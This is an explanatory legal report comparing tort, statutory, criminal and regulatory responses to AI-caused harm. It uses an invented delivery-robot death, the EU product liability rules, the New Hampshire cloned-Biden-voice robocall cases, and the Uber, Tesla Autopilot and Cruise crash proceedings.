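# Civil, criminal and regulatory responses to harm caused by AI: speed, proof and reach compared

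## The four routes and how they can be compared

Harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is handled mostly under law older than the technology, with no dedicated court or legal code. When an AI system injures a pedestrian, imitates a politician's voice or rejects job applicants for an unlawful reason, there are four possible routes. The person harmed can sue. A public lawyer, such as the attorney general of a US state, can sue under a particular statute. A prosecutor can bring criminal charges. A public agency can order the system off the road or fine the company behind it. Several of these routes are often used at once for the same event. They differ in speed and in the amount of proof required, and they do not all reach the same parties: the developer that builds the system, the deployer that uses it or offers it to others, and the user who operates or prompts it.

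### What each route is for

A tort suit is a civil claim for compensation under general law, such as negligence, defective product or wrongful death. The person harmed, or the family after a death, brings it to move the loss onto whoever caused it. A court can award money and sometimes an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, which a judge may issue urgently before a full trial. The claimant bears the cost, at least at first. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, and injury lawyers commonly work for a share of the award, often about a third, so they look for a large loss and a defendant with money. In Germany the loser normally pays both sides' legal costs. A claimant who wins may still go unpaid if the defendant is "judgment-proof", the lawyers' term for unable to pay.

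A statutory civil suit is brought under a particular statute, which sets who may sue and what they must prove. The claimant may be a single person, a class (a large group for whom a few members sue), a consumer association or an attorney general. Many such statutes set a sum per violation, so nobody has to value the harm in money, which matters when each victim lost little, as with an unwanted phone call. Some also require a losing defendant to pay the claimant's legal fees. When an attorney general sues, taxpayers fund the case, the attorney general decides whether to settle, and penalties usually go to the state, though the suit can also seek refunds for victims.

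Ordinarily, only the state can bring a criminal prosecution, which aims to convict and punish. It is the only route that can send the wrongdoer to prison. The public pays for the case, but the victim loses control of it, because the prosecutor decides whether to charge, whom, and with what. Victims in France can join the state's case and claim compensation in the same trial, while American victims mostly depend on the judge to order restitution.

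Regulator action covers the orders, fines, licence suspensions and recalls that a public agency issues under its own powers. Anyone can complain to an agency, but the agency decides whether to act. It can act on a danger before anybody gets hurt. Taxes or industry levies fund the agency, and victims rarely receive any of the fines. An agency's power also usually ends at the border, so a foreign company with no office or assets in the country can sometimes ignore it.

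### One accident, two standards of proof

Suppose a supermarket runs delivery robots on city pavements. One November evening, a robot fails to stop, knocks down a pedestrian and kills him. The rules that apply to this invented case are real.

Investigators learn from the robot's log that its software labelled the man as a shadow for two seconds before the impact. They also find that the developer had sent out an update nine days earlier to reduce needless stops, and that one of its engineers had written to a colleague that detection at dusk looked worse, though this might be noise. The supermarket had agreed to wipe the cameras every morning but has no record of wiping this one. An expert puts the chance that the update caused the failure at 70%, and the chance that a dirty lens did at 30%.

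In an American or English civil court, the family must show that its case is more likely than not to be true. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and Americans call it the preponderance of the evidence. If the court finds the case 70% likely to be true, the family normally recovers its whole loss, not 70% of it. If the court had preferred the dirty lens as the explanation, the family could have recovered from the supermarket instead, so a sensible lawyer would sue both.

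A prosecutor with the same file must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard the law uses. Judges generally refuse to put a number on it, but a three-in-ten chance that a dirty lens killed the man is clearly a reasonable doubt. The standard applies to every element of the crime, which makes it harder to meet. Jurors who felt 90% sure of each of three independent elements would be only about 73% sure of all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The family could still sue after an acquittal, because it would show only that the prosecution had not met the higher standard.

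The other two routes can avoid the argument about the lens. A safety agency could halt the fleet the next morning if it found that the robots posed an unacceptable risk, without first establishing why the man died. If the developer had advertised the robots as safe in the dark, an attorney general could sue over the advertisement rather than the death.

The family would find it harder to prove their case in much of continental Europe. National civil courts often demand a high degree of probability, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) in the EU's new law on defective products, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Evidence that makes the family's case 70 per cent likely might not be enough there, even for a civil claim.

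### The guilty mind, and whose it is

For most serious crimes, prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind as well as causation. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many US states have drawn on, sets out four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness (consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed). Criminal negligence requires a gross departure from ordinary care, which negligence in a tort suit does not.

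Software has no state of mind that the law recognises, so the prosecutor has to find one in a person. In the robot case, the engineer noticed something but doubted it, and the manager who approved the update never saw the message, so neither looks reckless. A user who types a request for an illegal image is much easier to prosecute, because the prompt is close to a written record of intention.

A company has no mind of its own either, and legal systems disagree about whose mind counts as the company's. US federal courts take a broad view. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision, a company has been liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But a single employee must usually have had the guilty mind. In 1987 a federal appeals court let jurors combine what several Bank of New England employees each knew, but other courts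 have been wary of that method.

English law long took a narrower view. In 1971 the House of Lords let the supermarket chain Tesco escape conviction over a misleading price because the store manager at fault did not count as the company's "directing mind". This test makes larger firms harder to convict, because their directors are further from the mistake. Parliament has gradually limited it. A 2007 Act created an offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how senior management organised the company's activities, and a 2023 Act made companies liable for economic crimes by senior managers. Some British workplace-safety offences require no guilty mind, so in the robot case the supermarket might face a safety charge where a manslaughter charge would fail. Germany fines companies through administrative law instead of convicting them.

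Courts cannot imprison a company, and a conviction can make it lose public contracts and so hurt employees who did nothing wrong. Partly for that reason, American and British prosecutors often sign deferred prosecution agreements with companies. The company admits facts and pays or reforms, and prosecutors later drop the charges if it complies.

### When a court checks the regulator

An agency can act quickly because it does not need a judge's approval first. A judge may review the order later, and the order's value depends on how strict that review is.

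In the United States, courts usually uphold an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, even if the court would have found otherwise. But in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The same year, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, it ruled that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, seeks civil penalties for fraud. An American agency may therefore find it easier to stop a product than to fine its maker.

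English courts reviewing an official decision mostly consider its lawfulness rather than its merits. Some statutes, however, let a company appeal to a specialist tribunal that can decide the facts afresh, as with data-protection fines. When the European Commission fines the maker of a general-purpose AI model under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

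### Why AI makes proof harder

The family in the invented accident had unusually strong evidence: a readable log, a candid email and an expert willing to give a number. Real claimants often start with only an injury and a company's denial.

Large AI models learn their behaviour from data, and their own engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The same input can produce different outputs on different days, and the developer may have updated the system by the time an expert examines it. Responsibility is also hard to assign when one company trains the model, another adapts it, a third sells a service built on it, and the user writes the request, because each defendant can blame another. The developer holds the logs and test results that might settle the matter. These problems raise the upfront cost of a claim, and some victims will decide not to bring one.

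American claimants can address the last of these problems through pre-trial discovery, a long-standing procedure that lets them demand the other side's documents. Many European courts give claimants far less access to such documents. The European Union has tried to close the gap with a law that takes effect within days and a proposal that it abandoned.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

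The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. Because it is a directive, member states must write its content into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

Under the old law, it was open to argument whether software was a product. The new law lists software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software that is developed and supplied outside any commercial activity. It also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The exclusion for information could make claims about chatbots harder to win, because a developer may argue that the chatbot is a product but its harmful sentences are information. No court has yet ruled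 on this point under the new law.

The claimant must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not fault, so the engineer's email would hardly matter in the robot case. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including foreseeable misbehaviour by children, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Warnings alone do not make a defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, according to the European Union recitals.

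The claimant first presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. On request, the court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. The defendant may have to compile new documents and present them in a form that an outsider can follow. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), describes this disclosure duty as a significant change in countries with limited discovery. Belgium's government has acknowledged that it goes beyond the country's existing rules.

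The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it malfunctioned obviously in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.

For AI, the fallback rule may prove the most useful. If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. In the robot case, the rule could make the family's 70% enough in a country whose courts normally require more,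 unless the developer could show that the dirty lens was to blame.

The directive does not define "likely", so judges will have to decide what threshold it sets. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals already use less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties". This may conflict with the rule that member states must neither strengthen nor weaken the common standard.

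Defendants can still avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from a software update, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. The robot's update nine days earlier would clearly fall within that exception. Defendants can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers have obvious reasons to try this defence, but its availability will vary by country, since Finland excludes it and Germany broadly keeps it.

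If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets a victim claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, as well as the manufacturer. If there is no importer or representative, the firm that handles warehousing and dispatch is liable.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the new law. The European Union text covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not grounds for a claim by themselves. The new law would therefore not help a job applicant rejected by hiring software, or a company whose servers an AI agent broke into. If a regulator recalls a product, the court must take the recall into account but may not presume a defect from the recall alone.

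Timing further limits the new directive's effect. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 law unless an update or continued learning substantially modifies them, in which case they count as newly placed on the market. Member states are also late. In the late summer of 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had implemented the directive (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Germany's parliament passed its version on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Under EU law a person cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company, so an Austrian victim would have to rely on the old statute, read as generously as its wording allows.

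### The directive that the Commission withdrew

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It was meant for people suing under national fault rules, where the claimant must show that somebody acted wrongly. The European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*, lists the proposal's two main tools: a rebuttable presumption of causality, and a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. Parliament had asked for more in 2020, when it called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI.

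The Commission announced the withdrawal of its AI liability proposal in its work programme of 11 February 2025 and made it formal in a notice of 6 October 2025. According to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), from the European Association of Private International Law, the stated reason was that no agreement was in sight. The proposal also had opponents in Parliament, where the internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary.

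The argument resumed in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. The Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake, and Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's reply is stronger on prevention than on compensation, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but gives an injured person no claim for damages. People whose losses the product law does not cover must still prove fault under ordinary national law, which differs across the 27 member states.

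Liability for harm caused during testing is a further gap. Under the revised product directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the renewed calls for liability rules to incidents in which AI agents caused harm before commercial release. Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that covers development and testing.

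### Two measures of speed

The time a route takes can be measured from the date of the harm to either the first binding step or the final outcome, and the two results can differ by years. The first binding step is the first order, suspension, charge, judgment or signed settlement that legally obliges a party to do something. Filing a lawsuit or opening an investigation does not count. The final outcome is the judgment after appeal, settlement, acquittal, sentence, final fine or closed file that ends the route. For the robot accident, a plausible set of invented dates might look like this.

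| Route | First binding step | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tort suit | Settlement, day 600 | The same settlement, day 600 |
| Statutory civil suit | Injunction against the advertisement, day 200 | Agreed judgment, day 900 |
| Criminal prosecution | Charge, day 400 | Acquittal, day 1,450 |
| Regulator action | Fleet suspended, day 1 | Court upholds the fine, day 1,900 |

When the routes are ranked by their first steps, the regulator comes well ahead and the tort suit comes last, but ranking them by final outcomes reverses the order. First steps can mislead because a criminal charge, though it requires the accused to answer in court, may end without a conviction, and a fine that makes headlines can be reduced on appeal or go unpaid. Looking only at final outcomes also misleads, because it leaves out the one action that took the robots off the pavement. The routes also slow each other down.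 Civil judges sometimes pause a suit while a prosecution is pending, since a defendant who faces prison can refuse to testify.

### Nine groups of cases

The comparison uses nine groups of cases: a cloned presidential voice, crashes of self-driving and driver-assisted cars, a face-recognition database, discriminatory hiring and lending software, suicides linked to chatbots, a university shooting, sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, convictions over AI-made sexual material, and break-ins by AI agents. In each group, someone tried at least one of the four routes and left dated public records. The comparison is fairest where several routes dealt with the same harm, because the facts are the same.

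The nine groups of cases cannot give a success rate, because nobody knows how many harms led to no claim, and private settlements and arbitration hide others. The cases over-represent the United States and defendants well known enough to attract press coverage. Prosecutors choose cases they expect to win, so a high conviction rate may reflect their caution more than the strength of criminal law. Recent cases also distort the measures of speed, because only the quick proceedings over a harm that occurred in 2026 have finished, and an open case gives only a minimum duration. The cases alone cannot show whether the prospect of sanctions changes conduct, because a company that took more care and hurt nobody does not appear in them.

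## The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire, 2024: every route against one man

Hardly anyone disputes the facts of the New Hampshire robocalls. One man admitted arranging them, and a federal agency, a state prosecutor and a group of voters each pursued him over the same evening's calls. The agency fined him $6 million, a jury acquitted him, and a civil court ordered him to pay $22,500. He says he will not pay either amount.

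### The calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, had a contract to get Dean Phillips onto the ballot in two other states. Phillips, a congressman, was challenging President Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement in the robocalls, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), and Kramer has said the campaign knew nothing about them.

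The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, used interviews and subpoenaed emails to reconstruct the preparations in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January 2024, Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, an acquaintance who worked as a street magician in New Orleans and knew AI tools. Carpenter ran it through software from ElevenLabs, a synthetic speech company, and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

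Kramer also hired Voice Broadcasting, a firm that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, and gave it a list of likely Democratic voters. On Sunday evening, two days before the state's presidential primary, the firm placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of its sister company, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to put some of them onto the telephone network. The recording imitated Biden telling listeners to "save your vote for the November election". The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign to write in Biden's name. Biden was not on the ballot because the party's national committee had moved New Hampshire out of its traditional early slot and the state was voting early anyway.

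Sullivan reported the calls the next morning, and the state attorney general announced an investigation the same day. An industry group that traces illegal calls followed them back through Lingo to Life Corporation. On 7 February, 17 days after the calls, Life Corporation gave the FCC Kramer's name in response to a subpoena. Carpenter went public on 23 February, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. Nobody had to explain how the voice model worked, so most of the usual problems of proof with AI did not arise.

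### A fine that does not yet bind

The regulators acted first against the companies. On 6 February the FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter and told other carriers they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not deal with illegal robocalls within 48 hours. The New Hampshire attorney general issued a cease-and-desist order to Life Corporation the same day. These actions came 16 days after the calls and two weeks after the vote, so they could help only with later campaigns.

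On 23 May the FCC proposed to fine Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. The Act forbids knowingly causing misleading caller ID information to be sent with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each call it checked, and doubled it because it judged the conduct intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. Applying the same rate to every call would have brought the fine to about $19 million. Kramer acknowledged the notice by email but never answered it, and the commission confirmed the fine in an order released on 30 September 2024. Jessica Rosenworcel, then its chairwoman, warned that the commission would find and penalise anyone who copied him.

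Kramer was still refusing to pay in December 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and he may never have to. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that nobody has to pay an FCC fine until the Justice Department sues and wins. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the case concerned mobile carriers the FCC had fined over customers' location data. The carriers argued that the *Jarkesy* ruling entitled them to a jury, but the court disagreed because FCC fines are not binding. The FCC cannot seize the money, an unpaid fine accrues no interest, and the agency may not hold the unpaid fine against the person in other proceedings. If the Justice Department sues, the defendant can have a fresh jury trial in which the FCC's findings carry no weight.

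The same collection procedure applies to Kramer, so his $6 million fine is in effect a claim that the government can take to court until late September 2029. No binding step has yet been taken to enforce the fine, the largest penalty in the case, and he has so far faced no legal consequences for ignoring it.

Lingo behaved differently. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 the company denied any part in producing the calls and insisted that it had followed the rules. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine. On 21 August 2024, day 213, Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to vet its customers more thoroughly and apply strict caller ID checks. It probably behaved this way largely because a carrier, unlike a political consultant, has to keep dealing with the FCC and with other carriers, which the FCC can allow to block its calls.

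### The prosecution

The state indicted Kramer on 23 May 2024, day 123, the same day the FCC proposed its fine. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) lists 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for each of 13 named voters in four counties. The state later combined the cases into one trial in Belknap County, with 11 counts of each kind. The maximum sentences for those counts totalled 88 years.

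Kramer told the jury that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI and did not regret them. The Associated Press' *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025) reported that he also said he had not considered the primary a real election, because the national party had not sanctioned it. Sullivan testified that Kramer had given her the same explanation by phone and that she had not believed him.

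Prosecutors tried to keep the argument about the primary out of the trial. Judge Elizabeth Leonard refused in March 2025, ruling that the party's actions and Kramer's understanding of them were relevant to his motive and intent. According to the Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025), she did accept as fact that the state had held its primary as defined by law, though jurors would be free to reject that.

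The defence answered the impersonation charges separately, arguing that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary, Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. On 13 June 2025, day 509, the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts.

### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a civic group that encourages voting, sued in federal court in March 2024 with its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call. They sued Kramer, Lingo, Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting under four laws. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act forbids attempts to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids calls to home lines with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed or an exemption applies. One New Hampshire statute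 requires recorded political messages to identify who is behind them and who is paying, and another forbids knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from.

Kramer never responded, so on 29 August 2024 the court entered a default, which meant it would treat the plaintiffs' factual allegations against him as true. He told the Associated Press, in a report Insurance Journal carried, that he had ignored the suit because a jury had already acquitted him. But the default came more than nine months before the acquittal.

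Two of the companies asked the court to dismiss the case. The court refused in March 2025, ruling that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters. Lingo settled, and the claims against it ended on 26 March, day 430. On 29 May, day 494, the court approved a consent judgment against the other two companies, according to Free Speech For People's *Court-Approved Settlement Resolves League of Women Voters' Robocall Lawsuit* (2025). In it, the companies acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", the League of Women Voters reported.

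Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) set out the case against Kramer, and the district judge adopted it on 21 November 2025, day 670. The three voters had all recognised the call as a fake and voted, but each could still claim the sums fixed by statute, $500 under the federal telephone law and $2,000 under the two state laws. The judge trebled the total to $7,500 per voter because Kramer had acted knowingly. The whole award would not have paid for twenty months of litigation. The plaintiffs could afford the case because a non-profit, Free Speech For People, represented them alongside the law firm Akin Gump.

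The judgment also bars Kramer nationwide from using a convincingly faked recording of someone in automated election calls without that person's consent, and from several related practices. This injunction may matter more than the money, since a judge can punish a breach as contempt of court even if Kramer has no assets. The plaintiffs also wanted a general order to obey the three sets of laws, but the magistrate judge found that too vague.

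A League official called the decision a "critical precedent", which seems too strong because an undefended judgment settles no contested question of law. The magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that private people can sue under section 11(b), a point on which courts disagree. The March 2025 ruling is the better precedent because the companies had argued the other side.

### Why the jury and the civil court disagreed

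The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire responded to the acquittal by noting that the civil claims arose under different statutes and carried a lower burden of proof. Both points are correct, but the lower burden explains less of the difference in outcome than it seems to, because Kramer defaulted and no civil judge weighed the evidence on the balance of probabilities. The FCC did examine evidence, but Kramer offered it no defence. Only the 2025 jury has decided the case after hearing his side.

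The differences between the laws matter most for the impersonation charges. The criminal statute covers a caller who "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". If Biden was not a candidate in that primary, there was no offence, however certain the jurors were about who had arranged the call. The much wider civil statute on the origin of calls covers any call that contains information about a candidate or party, and the false caller ID was enough to break it. The rule against unrequested recorded calls requires a guilty mind only for damages to be tripled.

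The caller ID law also left Kramer with fewer defences. He told investigators that he had used Sullivan's number because he knew she "would blow it up". At his trial, this fitted the claim that he wanted publicity for a warning. Under the caller ID law, it helped the FCC, which found that he had meant to harm Sullivan by sending her a stream of pointless calls. That finding does not depend on whether the primary was a real election or whether Biden was running in it.

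The two findings on voter suppression do conflict. Prosecutors had to prove that Kramer knowingly tried to use deception to deter people from voting, and the FCC found that he had intended this. The evidence of his intent was mixed. He chose a victim who was sure to alert the press, which is consistent with a publicity stunt. But Carpenter said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails and had told him that nobody could trace the call, which would be odd if Kramer meant the call as a public warning. A juror who found the warning story unlikely but possible had to acquit, so the standard of proof may well have decided these counts. The jurors gave no reasons, though, and some may instead have agreed that the primary did not count.

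### Time taken, and who escaped

The days in the table run from the calls of 21 January 2024.

| Route and target | First binding step | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator action, companies | Order to Life Corporation, day 16 | Lingo's $1 million settlement, day 213 |
| Regulator action, Kramer | None | Open; fine unpaid in December 2025 |
| Criminal prosecution, Kramer | Indictment, day 123 | Acquittal, day 509 |
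| Statutory civil suit, companies | Lingo's settlement, by day 430 | Consent judgment, day 494 |
| Statutory civil suit, Kramer | Default judgment, day 670 | The same judgment, day 670 |

Every route was too slow to affect the vote, held two days after the calls. Sullivan spent the evening of the calls and the following day correcting the message for as many people as she could reach. The companies settled with the regulator and in the civil suit before Kramer's own cases ended, and only Lingo is known to have paid a penalty.

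The only consequence connected with ElevenLabs was that it suspended the account behind the recording. The FCC identified the company's software but imposed nothing on the company, and the League did not sue it. The laws in these cases cover false caller ID, the placing of calls, and attempts to deter or intimidate voters. ElevenLabs had only supplied a general tool to Carpenter, who, by Kramer's account, did not know how Kramer would use the recording. A claim against the company would have needed a law requiring makers of voice-cloning tools to prevent people from copying a real person's voice without consent, and none of these laws does that.

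## Self-driving and driver-assistance crashes: Uber, Cruise and Tesla

California requires a permit to run a car with nobody at the wheel, whereas selling voice-cloning software needs no official permission. An authority that grants permission can also withdraw it. Officials stopped Uber's test cars in Arizona eight days after a fatal crash, and Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco 22 days after a serious one. Tesla had no permit to lose over Autopilot because the system steers and controls the speed for a driver who stays legally in charge, and so didn't require one. The largest award over an Autopilot crash concerns a death in April 2019 and is still under appeal.

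### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a dark street with her bicycle. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, found that Uber's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), the system failed to classify her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object, or to predict that she would move into the car's path. Uber had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking and relied on a backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. The authorities say Vasquez was looking down at a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was reading Uber's staff messages on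 a work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat.

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests on 26 March, eight days after the crash. Arizona had attracted self-driving companies by imposing few requirements on them, and the NTSB later listed the state transport department's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. Uber had already stopped testing in every city the day after the crash, so the suspension mainly stopped it from restarting when it chose. In May, Uber announced that it was closing its Arizona operation.

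By 29 March, 11 days after the crash, Uber had also settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum. Few claims over a death end that quickly, but Uber had obvious reasons to settle. Police had released video of the crash, and a lawsuit would have let the family's lawyers demand internal records about the disabled braking and the decision to put one employee in the car instead of two. No civil court examined those decisions, although the NTSB later published much of the evidence about them.

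The criminal case took far longer. Prosecutors in Maricopa County had run a campaign with Uber against drunk driving, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. On 4 March 2019, day 351, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave no reasons, but recommended more expert work on what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Maricopa's prosecutors took the case back, and on 15 September 2020, day 912, they announced that they had charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020).

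She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment on 28 July 2023, 1,958 days after the crash, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Negligent homicide would have carried at least a year in prison, KTNV reported, and under the plea agreement the conviction could become a misdemeanour once she completed probation.

### Why prosecutors charged the drivers

At the sentencing, Vasquez's lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame, and that with only one employee in the car a crash was bound to happen. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had one job, to watch the road. Both statements can be true, but only the prosecutor's was easy to turn into a criminal charge. Investigators had evidence of what Vasquez was doing in the seconds before the impact. To convict Uber, prosecutors would have had to prove gross negligence in a series of engineering and staffing decisions,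 each of which somebody could defend. Uber said, for example, that it had turned off the emergency braking to prevent erratic driving. The NTSB had also named Vasquez's inattention as the main cause of the crash, which would have helped Uber's lawyers argue that the company's decisions had not killed Herzberg.

Prosecutors in Los Angeles made a similar choice after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, on 29 December 2019, hit another car and killed the two people in it. They charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter, and nobody charged Tesla. The case became public in January 2022, about 750 days after the crash. NHPR reported that it was believed to be the first felony case against a driver using a partly automated system. Aziz Riad pleaded no contest, and in June 2023, about 1,280 days after the crash, a judge gave him two years' probation.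 A later order required him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

Traffic law helped the prosecution in both cases because it requires the person in the driver's seat to watch the road, whatever the software is doing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system over which they had limited control. The term only partly fits Vasquez. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber's safety plan relied on one person doing that for hours, but Uber was also paying her to do it. Neither driver went to prison, even though Vasquez had two earlier felony convictions, so the courts may also have doubted that the drivers deserved all the blame.

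### San Francisco, 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its system did not detect that she was underneath, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

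Cruise employees met with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, the next day. According to the suspension order by the California DMV (2023), the video they showed ended at the car's first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, day 22, it suspended Cruise's permits to offer driverless rides and to test cars without a driver.

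The department had far less to prove than a prosecutor would have had. It found only that the dragging had increased the risk of further injury to the woman and might have caused it. The car in the crash was operating under the permit for public service, but the department also stopped Cruise's driverless test cars, reasoning that they might respond to a pedestrian just as badly. It treated the incomplete account of 3 October as a danger in itself, because it could not judge the cars' safety without the facts.

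Under the state's rules, the DMV must suspend a testing permit immediately if it finds that public safety requires it. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but a request would not have lifted the suspension in the meantime. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had no set end date, and the department would restore the permits only when Cruise had met its requirements. Each week of delay hurt Cruise because it had to prove its cars safe before it could earn money from them again, whereas a criminal defendant benefits from delay because the prosecution must prove its case before the court can impose a penalty.

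The suspension legally applied only in California, and Cruise could still test there with a safety driver. Its practical effect was wider because Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide and, a month after the crash, recalled all 950 of its vehicles for a software update, Newsday reported. Waymo, its main rival in San Francisco, continued to operate.

The woman whom the car had dragged was compensated separately, through a later settlement with GM. The Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* described the settlement as multimillion-dollar, and press reports in May 2024, about day 225, put it at between $8 million and $12 million. In August 2023, before the suspension, the California Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over driverless cars with the DMV, had allowed Cruise to expand its paid service despite San Francisco's objections. On the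 day of the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) renewed the city's call for the commission to reverse that decision. In June 2024 the commission fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information about the crash.

### The criminal charge against Cruise

The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars within one day of learning of them and to update the report on the tenth day. The report must describe what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left the dragging out of its reports on 3 and 11 October and first included it in a report on 3 November, ten days after California had suspended its permits. NHTSA officials signed the order, a settlement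 with Cruise, on 26 September 2024, 360 days after the crash. Cruise accepted a $1.5 million penalty and two years of regular reports and meetings.

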